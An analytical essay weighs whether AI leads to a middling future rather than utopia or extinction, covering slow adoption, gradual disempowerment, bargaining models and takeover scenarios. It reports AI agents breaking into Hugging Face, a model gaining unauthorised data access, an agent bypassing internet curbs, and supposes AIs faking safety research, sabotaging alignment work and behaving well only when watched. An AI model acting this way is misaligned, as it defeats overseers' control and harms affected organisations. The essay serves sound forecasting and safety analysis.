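The best-known case for a middling future is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute and written by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They describe what they regard as the "median outcome" and say that they haven't tried to quantify probabilities. They don't claim that this outcome is the most likely one, and a median outcome can be very unlikely. If someone ranks futures by how much AI changes and gives 45% to hardly any change, 10% to moderate change and 45% to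 total upheaval, their median outcome is moderate change, which they think is the least likely of the three.

### Slow adoption

By "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor don't mean minor, since they also call electricity and the internet normal technologies. They mean that AI is a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that its largest effects will take decades. Their main reason is that a new capability has to pass through several stages before it changes the economy. Narayanan's slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each:

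- invention, when researchers develop a new method, such as large language models;
- innovation, when companies turn the method into products, such as an AI code editor;
- early adoption, when individuals start using the products, for example to make simple apps;
- adaptation, when people change what they do because of the technology, for example by having software tailored to each user.

Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can go. A Quartz newsletter defending the "boring middle" gives the example of factory owners who got electric power and then spent years experimenting with layouts, training and production methods before their productivity rose. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that so many things have to go right before AI transforms the economy that it will take decades, "not months or years".

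The economy has so far behaved as they would expect. Their May 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, replies to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepts their view of the labour market because economic growth has been average, American unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages have risen even in jobs that looked easy to automate. But this evidence is consistent both with slow adoption and with AI that isn't yet good enough to replace many people. Those who expect a sudden takeoff also expect the economy to look fairly ordinary until shortly before it.

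The main reply is that capable AI could speed up its own adoption. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), points out that a company adopting computers had to hire technicians, security experts and people to write specialist software. AGI could do all of that itself, and even plan the training of the company's staff. He defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25%, 50% and 75% chance that each of these will follow within a certain number of years:

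| What follows AGI | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI actually does half of all knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | Not given |
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| Humans could no longer stop AI from eliminating them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

The ten years Alexander allows for adoption is not very fast. He notes that the personal computer took about twenty, and that AI has so far spread faster than the computer did in nearly every way. He thinks regulation is a very strong argument for delay, though it has held back the driverless-taxi company Waymo by only about five years.

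He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about what happens during those ten years. His median for AI that outclasses human geniuses is only four years, so he expects it to arrive while businesses are still working out how to use AGI. If so, slow adoption would not give societies decades to adjust to one kind of AI before they had to deal with a much more powerful one.

Slow adoption makes an early utopia and sudden mass unemployment less likely, but it does much less to rule out a catastrophe. As Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, an attacker doesn't have to wait for a cautious organisation to redesign its workflows. An AI system that escapes from a laboratory before the public has ever used it doesn't have to wait either. For protection against catastrophe, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on society's ability to withstand and repair harm.

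### What past technologies suggest

No technology has yet brought paradise or ruin. The printing press, electricity and the internet changed the world piecemeal. Quartz points out that people dealt with many of the problems of industrial life. They wrote food-safety rules, and they made flying very safe through decades of crash investigations and better pilot training.

Predictions that a technology will change everything at once also have a poor record. Mounk recalls that at a 2017 meeting, a man who is now famous in Silicon Valley pointed at a green field and said robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months, but California still had a housing shortage in 2026.

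One way to turn such a record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened in none of *n* comparable cases, the rule gives the chance that it happens in the next one as:

1 / (n + 2)

If AI is compared with twenty major technologies, none of which led to utopia or catastrophe, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/22, or about 4.5%, for an extreme outcome. If only three past technologies are comparable, it gives 20%. If none are, it gives 50%, which is its default when there is no evidence. The estimate depends almost entirely on which technologies are counted as comparable, and the rule provides no way to choose them. The record is also slightly biased, because nobody would be alive to count a technology that had killed everyone.

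Critics of the comparison mostly accept that AI's effects may be slow to arrive. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay by oliviahelens, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. But a gradual start doesn't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies, and the essay says AI will probably change what it means to be human more than any of them did. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also thinks that people can't treat AI as a normal technology if it advances as much as he expects. Others object to the word "normal", as the education writer Audrey Watters did in a talk, *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026).

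The most important difference is that AI might do the inventing, whereas electricity only made inventors more productive. If AI systems improve AI, the time societies took to adapt to earlier technologies may be a poor guide to how much time they will get. Alexander calls this process, known as recursive self-improvement, one of the biggest blank spots in his view of the future. He thinks it could stall for lack of computing power or "go vertical".

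Even if AI follows the pattern of the Industrial Revolution, that might not be reassuring. In Mounk, *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, the philosopher Dan Williams expects AI to bring a revolution at least as large as the industrial one in much less time. Mounk asks in reply whether people in 1800 should have worried about the misery that industrial cities would bring before the world became much richer. The Industrial Revolution led to neither utopia nor catastrophe, but a person could have lived their whole life during its worst period.

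### Whether visible failures get repaired

Muddling through depends on failures that people notice, survive and learn from. Kapoor and Narayanan take their main example from the early internet. Self-spreading programs called worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. The solution was for companies to pay outsiders to report flaws, improve their browsers and operating systems, and automate their testing, rather than to restrict access to computers. Tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been freely available for years, and defenders have come to rely on them.

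Societies can also correct an overreaction. The American government once restricted the export of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

Kapoor and Narayanan write that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the American government has done little to make society more resilient. They also think that controls on powerful models delay the spread of similar capabilities by at most a few months. Their hopeful outcome therefore depends on money and legislation that governments have not yet provided.

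The events of 2026 test whether companies and governments learn from AI's failures. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its infrastructure. A few days later, OpenAI said that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking abilities, according to Hendrix (2026) in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse for this test.

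The quick disclosure supports the case for correction, but the way OpenAI found out does not. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the company didn't notice for several days that it had lost control of its models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, reports that researchers considered the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. This suggests that ordinary security measures could prevent such attacks, but that too few were in place.

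Anthropic then checked its own models and found three cases in which they had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' data. As the argument predicts, one company's failure had led a competitor to look for the same problem, but Anthropic did not look until that accident happened. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, compares the incidents to a virus escaping from a laboratory and concludes that the companies' controls are inadequate.

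Other failures took longer to become public, which counts against the idea that failures get corrected. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* mentions a May incident involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Both became public only after the Hugging Face attack. LawAI warns that similar incidents could go unreported unless regulators interpret the European reporting rules in light of their purpose.

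People who disagreed about what the attack meant could still agree on some fixes. *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who objected to a popular retelling about "secret AI civilizations" but saw a need to "massively improve" how companies test and isolate their models. In Hindustan Times' *'Primarily a PR story'*, the computer scientist John Thickstun dismissed OpenAI's account as public relations, but added that people can use the same hacking skills to make systems more secure. This supports the argument for correction if defenders get access to those skills in time.

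The companies also paused some of their work. OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August 2026 in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. This is stronger evidence that companies will correct problems than a statement of concern would be, because delays are expensive. But OpenAI's repairs were not enough. In September an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, and OpenAI responded by announcing a broader pause, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

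Political responses have so far been weaker. Platformer's *Congress proposes an AI kill switch* reports on a proposal that would protect people only if it became law and worked. On 29 September, six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord shows that safety failures can get the attention of a government that dislikes regulation. But it is voluntary, so a company can abandon it when it would matter most, after a competitor pulls ahead.

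On balance, 2026 supports the claim that visible failures prompt repairs, and gives much less support to the claim that the repairs are good enough. The difference matters if failures keep coming. Suppose AI causes 20 serious failures, and each has a 5% chance of becoming a catastrophe. The chance of avoiding catastrophe every time is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

If people learn enough from each failure to halve the risk that the next one becomes a catastrophe, the chance of getting through all 20 rises to about 90%. But if AI's growing power doubles that risk each time, the two effects cancel out, the risk stays at 5% per failure, and the chance of getting through all 20 is 36% again. Avoiding catastrophe therefore requires repairs to reduce the risk faster than AI's growing power raises it.

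An alarming failure might also come too late or not at all. Alexander gives a 50% chance of a "warning shot" before humans lose the ability to stop AI. He means a disaster or near-disaster that frightens people about AI as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 frightened them about terrorism. He expects clumsy AI systems to cause visible problems, but a system capable of the greatest harm might be clever enough to wait. Companies can also explain away small failures as ordinary bugs.

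Alexander still thinks precautions make a big difference. He puts the chance that the first AIs beyond human control will want to eliminate humanity at 20%, given the safety work companies are doing. He would put it at 50% if they took only the precautions that normal business incentives encourage.

### Bargains instead of annihilation

Some people expect a middling outcome even if AI systems have goals that conflict with ours, because conflict uses up resources and is risky. Criminal gangs and large companies usually divide up territory or look for new markets instead of trying to destroy each other. Humans could probably wipe out most jellyfish, but it is easier to swim elsewhere. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander near their young, which would be easy prey, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away.

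Counting such relationships overstates how common peace is when one side wants what the other has. Humans leave most ocean species alone because they want nothing those species have. Animals whose forests people wanted for farmland have done much worse, though usually nobody set out to harm them. An AI that needed land and energy could treat people the same way.

A simple model of bargaining shows what the balance of power does. Suppose humanity and an AI system compete for resources worth 100. The AI would win an all-out fight with probability *p*, and fighting would cost it *a* and humanity *h*. If it fights, it can expect 100*p* − *a*. Humanity can expect 100(1 − *p*) − *h*. Both sides do better with a deal if the AI's share is:

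more than 100*p* − *a* and less than 100*p* + *h*

If the AI has a 60% chance of winning and each side would lose 10 out of a total of 100 by fighting, any deal that gives the AI between 50 and 70 is better for both than war. But if the AI has a 99.9% chance of winning and would lose only 0.01 by fighting, it has no reason to accept less than 99.89, which would leave humanity with 0.11 at most.

Humans and an AI can reach a bargain without a balance of power, but the weaker side may get almost nothing. The bargain may also not last. If the AI is becoming more powerful, it will soon be able to demand better terms, and people who see this coming have a reason to fight while they still can. A promise by the AI to honour the original terms would help only if humans could enforce it or had good reason to trust the AI.

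Alexander describes a bargain that people could offer an AI while humans still have the advantage. Researchers who suspect the AI of faking its safety research could promise to include copies of it in the future if it hands over the real results. If it refuses, they would include rival AIs instead. The offer works only if the researchers can tell real results from fake ones and still control who gets a share of the future.

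People might not need bargaining power if AI systems care about humans a little, which Christiano thinks is possible. Alexander argues similarly that a human dictator in a world of great abundance would have no reason to be brutal except sadism. But people would then depend on the ruler's kindness, and whether an AI would have any is one of the main points in dispute.

### Gaps in the case for extinction

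Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, has looked for weaknesses in the argument that superhuman AI would probably be disastrous. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, breaks it into three steps:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed.
2. The outcomes that such systems want will probably be about as bad for us as an empty universe.
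3. If most of them have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because together they can take control from humans, whether suddenly or gradually.

At the first step, she distinguishes between different kinds of goal-directedness. A perfect maximiser always does whatever best achieves its objective, so it has a reason to seize anything that might help. A thermostat also works towards a goal, but it doesn't try to gain resources or control to achieve it. Many useful AI systems might fall between the two. For example, a system made of a vast number of if-then rules could keep a house tidy without looking for new ways to make it tidier.

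Businesses might even prefer such systems. Goal-directed AI is useful because it can work out for itself how to achieve something, but employers often prefer people who predictably follow rules to people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. If systems that relentlessly maximise a goal cause trouble for their users, companies have a reason to stop well short of building them.

One counterargument is that an AI with inconsistent preferences would have a reason to make them consistent, and so might turn itself into a maximiser. Grace replies that the attempt might fail. Suppose an AI prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it tries to fix this by valuing oranges and pears equally, its preferences will still be circular. Grace suspects that such attempts succeed more often than they fail, but she doesn't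 know.

Grace objects to the second step because an AI's values need not be perfect. People's values differ too, and few of us think that any future shaped by someone else's would be worthless, so the question is how close an AI's values must be to ours. Some people argue that value is fragile, because a future missing one ingredient, such as any dislike of boredom, could be dreadful. Grace compares this to saying that human faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. An AI trained on many pictures of faces almost never leaves out the nose, though a child drawing from memory might.

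She concedes that training could produce an AI that only pretends to share our values and whose real values could be almost anything. She also says that other people may be able to fill some of the gaps.

These gaps weaken the case for extinction, but not all of them strengthen the case for muddling through. Grace describes how the world might look if each gap mattered. In one scenario, AI systems make films, direct traffic and try to make Walmart as profitable as possible, and the world looks much like today's. In another, AI easily learns good enough values and creates something about as good as the best possible utopia. A forecaster who lowers the probability of extinction because of Grace's arguments must still decide how much of that probability to move to muddling through.

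The Hugging Face attack only partly fits the familiar-looking world Grace imagined, in which AI systems rarely do anything shocking. OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, "going to extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal", according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Hindustan Times. But the models were trying to solve a test, and nothing in that statement suggests a wider ambition to control the world.

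### Narayanan and Kapoor after the advances of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor still defend their thesis, which has never depended on AI progress slowing down. Some people warmed to it because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them, and in September 2025 *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) warned that they might have misunderstood the thesis. By the same logic, the more impressive models of 2026 don't refute it. The speed at which organisations change is a better test of the thesis than benchmark scores.

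At a large machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, Narayanan acknowledged that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research, and that anxiety had therefore reached his own field before many others. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) maintains that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't "losing sleep over it". He thinks nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work, though future jobs will be radically different.

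The condition about discontinuities makes the position easier to defend but less informative about the long run. Most people who expect extinction or utopia expect it to come after a discontinuity of this kind. If AI begins to improve itself rapidly, Narayanan can say that his framework no longer applies, even though this is what his critics were worried about. The original essay had a similar limit, since Narayanan and Kapoor described a world with far more advanced AI than today's and said that they did not know what would come after it.

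Narayanan and Kapoor have also looked for signs of the discontinuity. Their *At a glance* lists an August 2026 article that concludes from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Two cases are suggestive, but a result like this could go out of date within months. In October, The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026) introduced Narayanan as someone who still thinks AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies for history to be a guide.

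### Where a percentage could come from

None of these arguments includes a calculated probability of muddling through. Quartz gives no figure for its boring middle, and Grace doesn't add up her gaps. In Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, the computer scientist Jerry Kaplan compares the risk of extinction from AI to the risk that aliens land tomorrow, but that is also a judgment and covers only one of the extremes. The surveys and prediction platforms do produce totals for the middle, but these combine many people's judgments and don't come from a tested model.

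Alexander gives many percentages, though none for the middle. Once AI has passed the point where humans could stop it, he puts the chance that it wants to eliminate humanity at 20%. If it doesn't, he gives a further 30% chance that humanity permanently loses its potential in some other way, for example under an abhorrent regime. Taken together:

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 44%

Like any p(doom), this leaves the rest undivided. He describes his estimate of when that point will come as "hand-wavey".

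Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give a probability for muddling through, which is consistent with their 2024 article arguing that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. The same objection would apply to a precise probability of a middling outcome.

Narayanan's condition does suggest how a forecaster could structure the estimate. Let *x* be the probability of a discontinuity in AI progress by 2100. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the world has a 90% chance of being in the middle in 2100 without a discontinuity and a 20% chance with one. Then:

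P(middle) = 0.90 × (1 − x) + 0.20 × x

With these numbers, the middle gets 69% if a discontinuity has a 30% chance and 41% if it has a 70% chance. It stays above 50% as long as the chance of a discontinuity is below about 57%. Better evidence about adoption or past technologies could support the 90%, while evidence about repairs and bargains is relevant to both conditional figures. Only evidence about whether AI can take over its own development would help much in estimating *x*, the chance of a discontinuity.

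## Whether a muddled world could last

A muddled world can last for centuries only if the yearly chance of leaving it, for better or worse, falls close to zero. Slow adoption can't achieve that by itself, because it only delays the day when AI does most things better than people. After that, something else would have to protect people's place in the world, such as the goodwill of AI systems, a balance of power among rivals, or people's ownership of property. Those who think a muddled world is temporary argue that these protections would wear away.

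### A smooth transition that still ends badly

*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, concedes a lot to optimists. It assumes that superintelligent AI turns out somewhat nice, that experiments on weaker systems teach researchers a good deal, and that defensive systems stop AIs from improving themselves explosively. The new AI economy even leaves Earth alone as a protected zone. But nobody halts AI worldwide, and nobody fully solves alignment. The argument then runs as follows:

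1. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify.
2. Some of them will try to take as many resources as they can. One such lineage is enough.
3. At first there is plenty for everyone, but eventually the solar system runs out of unclaimed matter and energy.
4. No government or coalition is strong enough to stop the competition.
5. Natural selection takes over. Minds that grab more leave more descendants, which inherit the habit.
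6. All this happens hundreds or thousands of times faster than people are used to.

The author guesses that most biological humans would die within 10 to 80 years, but considers 80 years very unrealistic. The guess includes gentler outcomes in which people slowly die out, upload their minds under pressure, or have to give up their humanity faster than they would like. The author admits to "tons of model uncertainty".

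Selection works quickly when greedy organisations grow much faster than others. Suppose 1% of AI-run organisations reinvest everything and grow by 20% a year, while the other 99% spend half their income on things they value and grow by 10%. The greedy organisations catch up with all the others combined after about 53 years, because (1.20/1.10)⁵³ ≈ 100.

But looking after humans might cost an AI far less than half of its income. If it cost 1%, the kind organisations would grow by 19.8% a year instead of 20%. If they started level with the greedy ones, they would still have 48% of the total after 50 years. So the argument can't rest on growth rates alone. Greedy AIs would have to attack the kind ones, or the kind ones would have to stop being kind, perhaps because Earth had become too valuable to leave alone.

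The post gives reasons to expect this. Its author describes playing *Factorio*, a video game about building factories on an alien planet, and trying hard not to harm the natives. The only oil the author could find at first was in the middle of a native colony. The author eventually found oil elsewhere after spending a lot of time, but noticed how convenient it would have been if the colony weren't there, a temptation that real empires have often given in to.

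One commenter replied that if someone can defend a region of space against any attacker, people who lose the competition would miss out on the rest of the universe but needn't go extinct. Such an intermediate world could last a very long time.

AI systems might also see the danger and agree to prevent it. The author thinks they probably could, but only while the systems that care about anything worthwhile are still dominant. If they waited a year, generations of greedier systems might already have replaced them.

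### The steam engine of 1712

A reader who defends muddling through agreed that avoiding a bad future seems to require an almost godlike process, but had seen no plausible plan that included one. The reader imagined someone in 1712 who saw an early steam engine and wanted to make sure the technology turned out well. That person might have foreseen mills, ships and trains, but not nuclear weapons or the internet. Their detailed plan for a permanently good future would have failed, and would probably have done harm if it had achieved anything drastic.

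The reader was also afraid of a centralised, authoritarian future with no escape, and supported muddling through "only because I see no alternative".

The post's author accepted that people have a poor record of predicting the future. For example, the cotton gin was supposed to make slavery less bad, but it increased demand for cotton and led to far more slavery. Still, anyone who saw the first steam train and didn't expect enormous changes would have been badly wrong, so people can at least rule out some plans. The author also conceded that the world might muddle its way to lasting safeguards.

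The reader and the post disagree more about what to do than about the future. The reader recommends muddling through as a policy but would hesitate to call a good outcome likely, while the post predicts where that policy leads. Muddling through could be the best available policy and still not produce a world that lasts.

### When institutions stop needing people

The LessWrong argument is about competition for resources. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from the falling value of human labour. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people, and that this need could fade in the economy, culture and the state at the same time.

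In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Firms make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI does the work, most of those wages disappear. Firms that insist on close human oversight also lose business to firms that don't. People may stop training for a job before AI can do it, because they expect it soon will.

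Ideas have always needed people to keep them alive. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, gives the example of the Cathars in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. This medieval Christian sect rejected violence and sex, and it no longer exists. Once AI systems can create ideas and pass them to one another, an idea that ruins its human followers can outlive them.

Governments depend on their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States that live off oil already depend on them less and tend to give them less say. Human police can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but automated police might obey it.

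Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, people can afford things again, but they then rely for that income on a government that no longer needs them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of disempowerment. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than ever and have excellent public services, but have little influence over the economy or the government. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The relative version is an intermediate world by most definitions, yet Kulveit and colleagues treat humanity's permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe.

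The paper gives no probability of its own. It quotes Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, who in 2024 estimated an "additional 50% chance" that humanity gradually cedes control to AGI and goes extinct as a result. He put 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040.

Duvenaud's probability of "doom" by 2100 is 70–80%, according to Rob Wiblin's summary of the August 2025 interview. Doom here means the destruction of much of what humanity values, so it could include worlds where many people are still alive. Both figures are personal judgments by people who were already worried, and neither comes from a model.

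In July 2025, researchers held a workshop on what happens after AGI. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* gives no probabilities. Its author had still not heard of "any especially plausible trajectory" in which human interests are respected, but added that doom isn't obvious.

### Whether some people would stay in charge

The main criticism, made in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that some humans would keep their capital even after wages disappeared, and AIs could invest it for them. Power would then concentrate in a few people's hands instead of everyone losing it. The critic guesses that if researchers solve alignment, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

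A co-author of the paper replied that property rights are only as good as the state that enforces them. People can also keep formal power after losing real influence. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, though he now has very little say in how the government uses it.

Another reader objected that kings didn't lose their power peacefully. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave up power partly because they knew what had happened to others. By that analogy, AIs would take over a few countries violently and the rest would surrender, which is much closer to the traditional picture of an AI takeover.

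The criticism affects the share of intermediate worlds. A world with a few thousand owners and eight billion dependants might be a grim dictatorship, or fairly comfortable if the owners were generous. Either could lie between utopia and extinction.

Other critics think people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that scenarios of gradual decline include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it, and that in them society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion.

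Jedlička also argues that people respond to what they expect AI to do, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. These responses could cause a major social conflict before the most advanced AI arrives. His criticism is a reason to doubt a quiet decline, but it doesn't support the prediction of a quiet intermediate world.

A different objection is that losing power might not be so bad. Commenting on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett compared it to the decline of the aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution, which few people now regret. But aristocrats' children could find useful work in the new economy, and our children might not be able to if AI does everything better and more cheaply.

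### A balance among rivals

A multipolar world is most likely to stay balanced if there are few rivals, they deal with each other repeatedly, and each can see what the others are doing. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that the leaders of a few countries and AI companies could cooperate for these reasons, especially if truthful AI advises them.

Game theory shows when repeated dealings are enough. Let *R* be what each side gains per year from restraint, *T* what a side gains in the year it cheats, and *P* what each gets per year after cooperation collapses. If δ is the chance that the relationship continues for another year, restraint pays when:

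δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With *R* = 3, *T* = 5 and *P* = 1, restraint is worthwhile if the relationship has at least a 50% chance of continuing each year. If advanced AI raises *T*, the payoff from a surprise attack, from 5 to 50, the required chance rises to about 96%. If one attack brings permanent control, the threat of later retaliation doesn't deter anyone.

A technical breakthrough could end the balance even if everyone had honoured it until then, and so could a failure of inspection. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives the example of two countries that want their AI systems to check each other. Each system would need access to the other's code and training data, but neither country would allow this until it trusted the other's system.

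AI systems that obey their owners don't solve the problem. A commenter on the LessWrong post worried that rivalry between people who command superintelligent AIs would favour the most vicious, who would attack first. To prevent this, the rivals would need an enforceable agreement that nobody may order an AI to build weapons or improve itself at a hidden site.

The balance could also survive while life gets worse for everyone living under it. At the July 2025 workshop, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes argued that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, presented a rebuttal in which two states can reach an equilibrium that maintains welfare. His result is encouraging for a world dominated by the United States and China, but it assumes only two states.

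### Systems that stay partly aligned

Partial alignment might last because it is good enough for business. According to Schaeffer's (2025) notes, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith discussed the disadvantages of good behaviour at the same workshop. Aligned systems may be slower or more expensive to develop and use. Their values can also be a disadvantage, since a system that refuses to lie will lose some sales to one that will lie. If customers rarely notice the difference, companies may keep selling systems that behave well only when somebody can check.

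*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that this middle level of alignment is stable. People will put millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a human. Fairly well-aligned systems will make their successors better aligned, while badly aligned ones may sabotage the work or not care whether it succeeds.

A simple model captures the idea. Let *f* be the share of important tasks in which AI does something its users wouldn't want, and suppose each generation multiplies it by *k*:

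f(next) = k × f(now)

Starting from 10%, the share falls to about 1% after ten generations if *k* is 0.8 and rises to about 62% if *k* is 1.2. It stays at 10% only if *k* is exactly 1, so partial alignment looks like a brief stage before something much better or much worse.

But new systems also do harder work, which creates new ways to fail. Suppose each generation removes a fifth of the old failures and adds new ones equal to one percentage point. Then *f* settles at 5% and stays there:

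f = 0.8f + 1%, so f = 5%

The critic allows for something like this, because alignment may get harder as AI becomes more intelligent and its tasks more complex. Even a steady 5% failure rate could become intolerable if AI began to run armies and power grids, because each failure would do more damage.

### A mediocre order that nobody can change

An intermediate world could also last because nobody can change it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst regimes have needed people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A government with automated security forces might have no such limit, and could predict and stop a protest before it began.

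Longer lives could have a similar effect, because cultures often change as older generations die, and this would happen less if medicine could prevent ageing. AI might also stop opinions from changing more directly. Another speaker at the workshop described research on a feedback loop in which language models influence what people write, and that writing then influences the models, until a belief or practice becomes locked in.

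A mediocre order could last without a dictator. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario in which people gradually hand nearly all influence to AI systems that don't seek power but aren't properly aligned. These systems do a little for their owners and use more than 99% of the resources for things that have no value to any human. Nobody in charge expects to die, so nobody has a strong selfish reason to stop it, and many come to believe that nothing is wrong. The paper calls this scenario more convincing than expected, but still unlikely.

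Preventing the competition described in the LessWrong post could itself cause lock-in, because some authority would have to police everyone permanently to stop greedy minds from spreading. According to the post, the economist Robin Hanson objects that this would take an absurd amount of power and might suppress much valuable change. The post agrees that the authority would need the judgment to let good changes through. An authority with enough power but too little judgment could keep humanity safe but slightly miserable for a very long time.

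A world can't have unchecked competition and lock-in at the same time. Competition continues only if nobody can stop it, while lock-in requires a dominant power or a pact among all the major powers. A regime that controls just one country still has to keep up with the others, and its leaders may turn against each other. The probability of a permanently mediocre world therefore depends heavily on whether anyone gains enough power to stop the competition, and on how they use that power.

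### What could be visible by 2036

Ten quiet years would say little about whether a muddled world can last, but these developments would show which mechanisms are at work:

| Mechanism | What to look for by 2036 |
|---|---|
| Competition among AI-run organisations | Whether AI systems pay for their own computing power with money they earn, and whether firms with little human oversight outgrow the rest |
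| Fading need for people | Labour's share of national output, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and whether governments raise more from AI profits than from wages |
| Balance among rivals | Whether rivals allow inspections of their training runs, and how far the leader is ahead |
| Partial alignment | Whether serious failures per task fall towards zero, level off or rise with each generation, especially in work that is hard to check |
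| Lock-in | Whether leaders who lose elections still leave office, and whether governments stop AI from helping people to organise protests |

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures of this kind, including AI's share of major business decisions and of popular culture. They admit that nobody has a good external standard for judging how well an economy or a government serves people. They also don't yet know how to distinguish AI that helps people do more from AI that takes away their influence.

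The labour share could be particularly misleading. In one model in their paper, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. High wages in 2036 would therefore be consistent with either a lasting intermediate world or one about to end.

The automation of armies and police may give an earlier warning than job losses, because a government could hand much of its military to AI while most people still had jobs. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is that people slowly lose influence until AI runs much of the military, and then something sudden happens, such as a coup.
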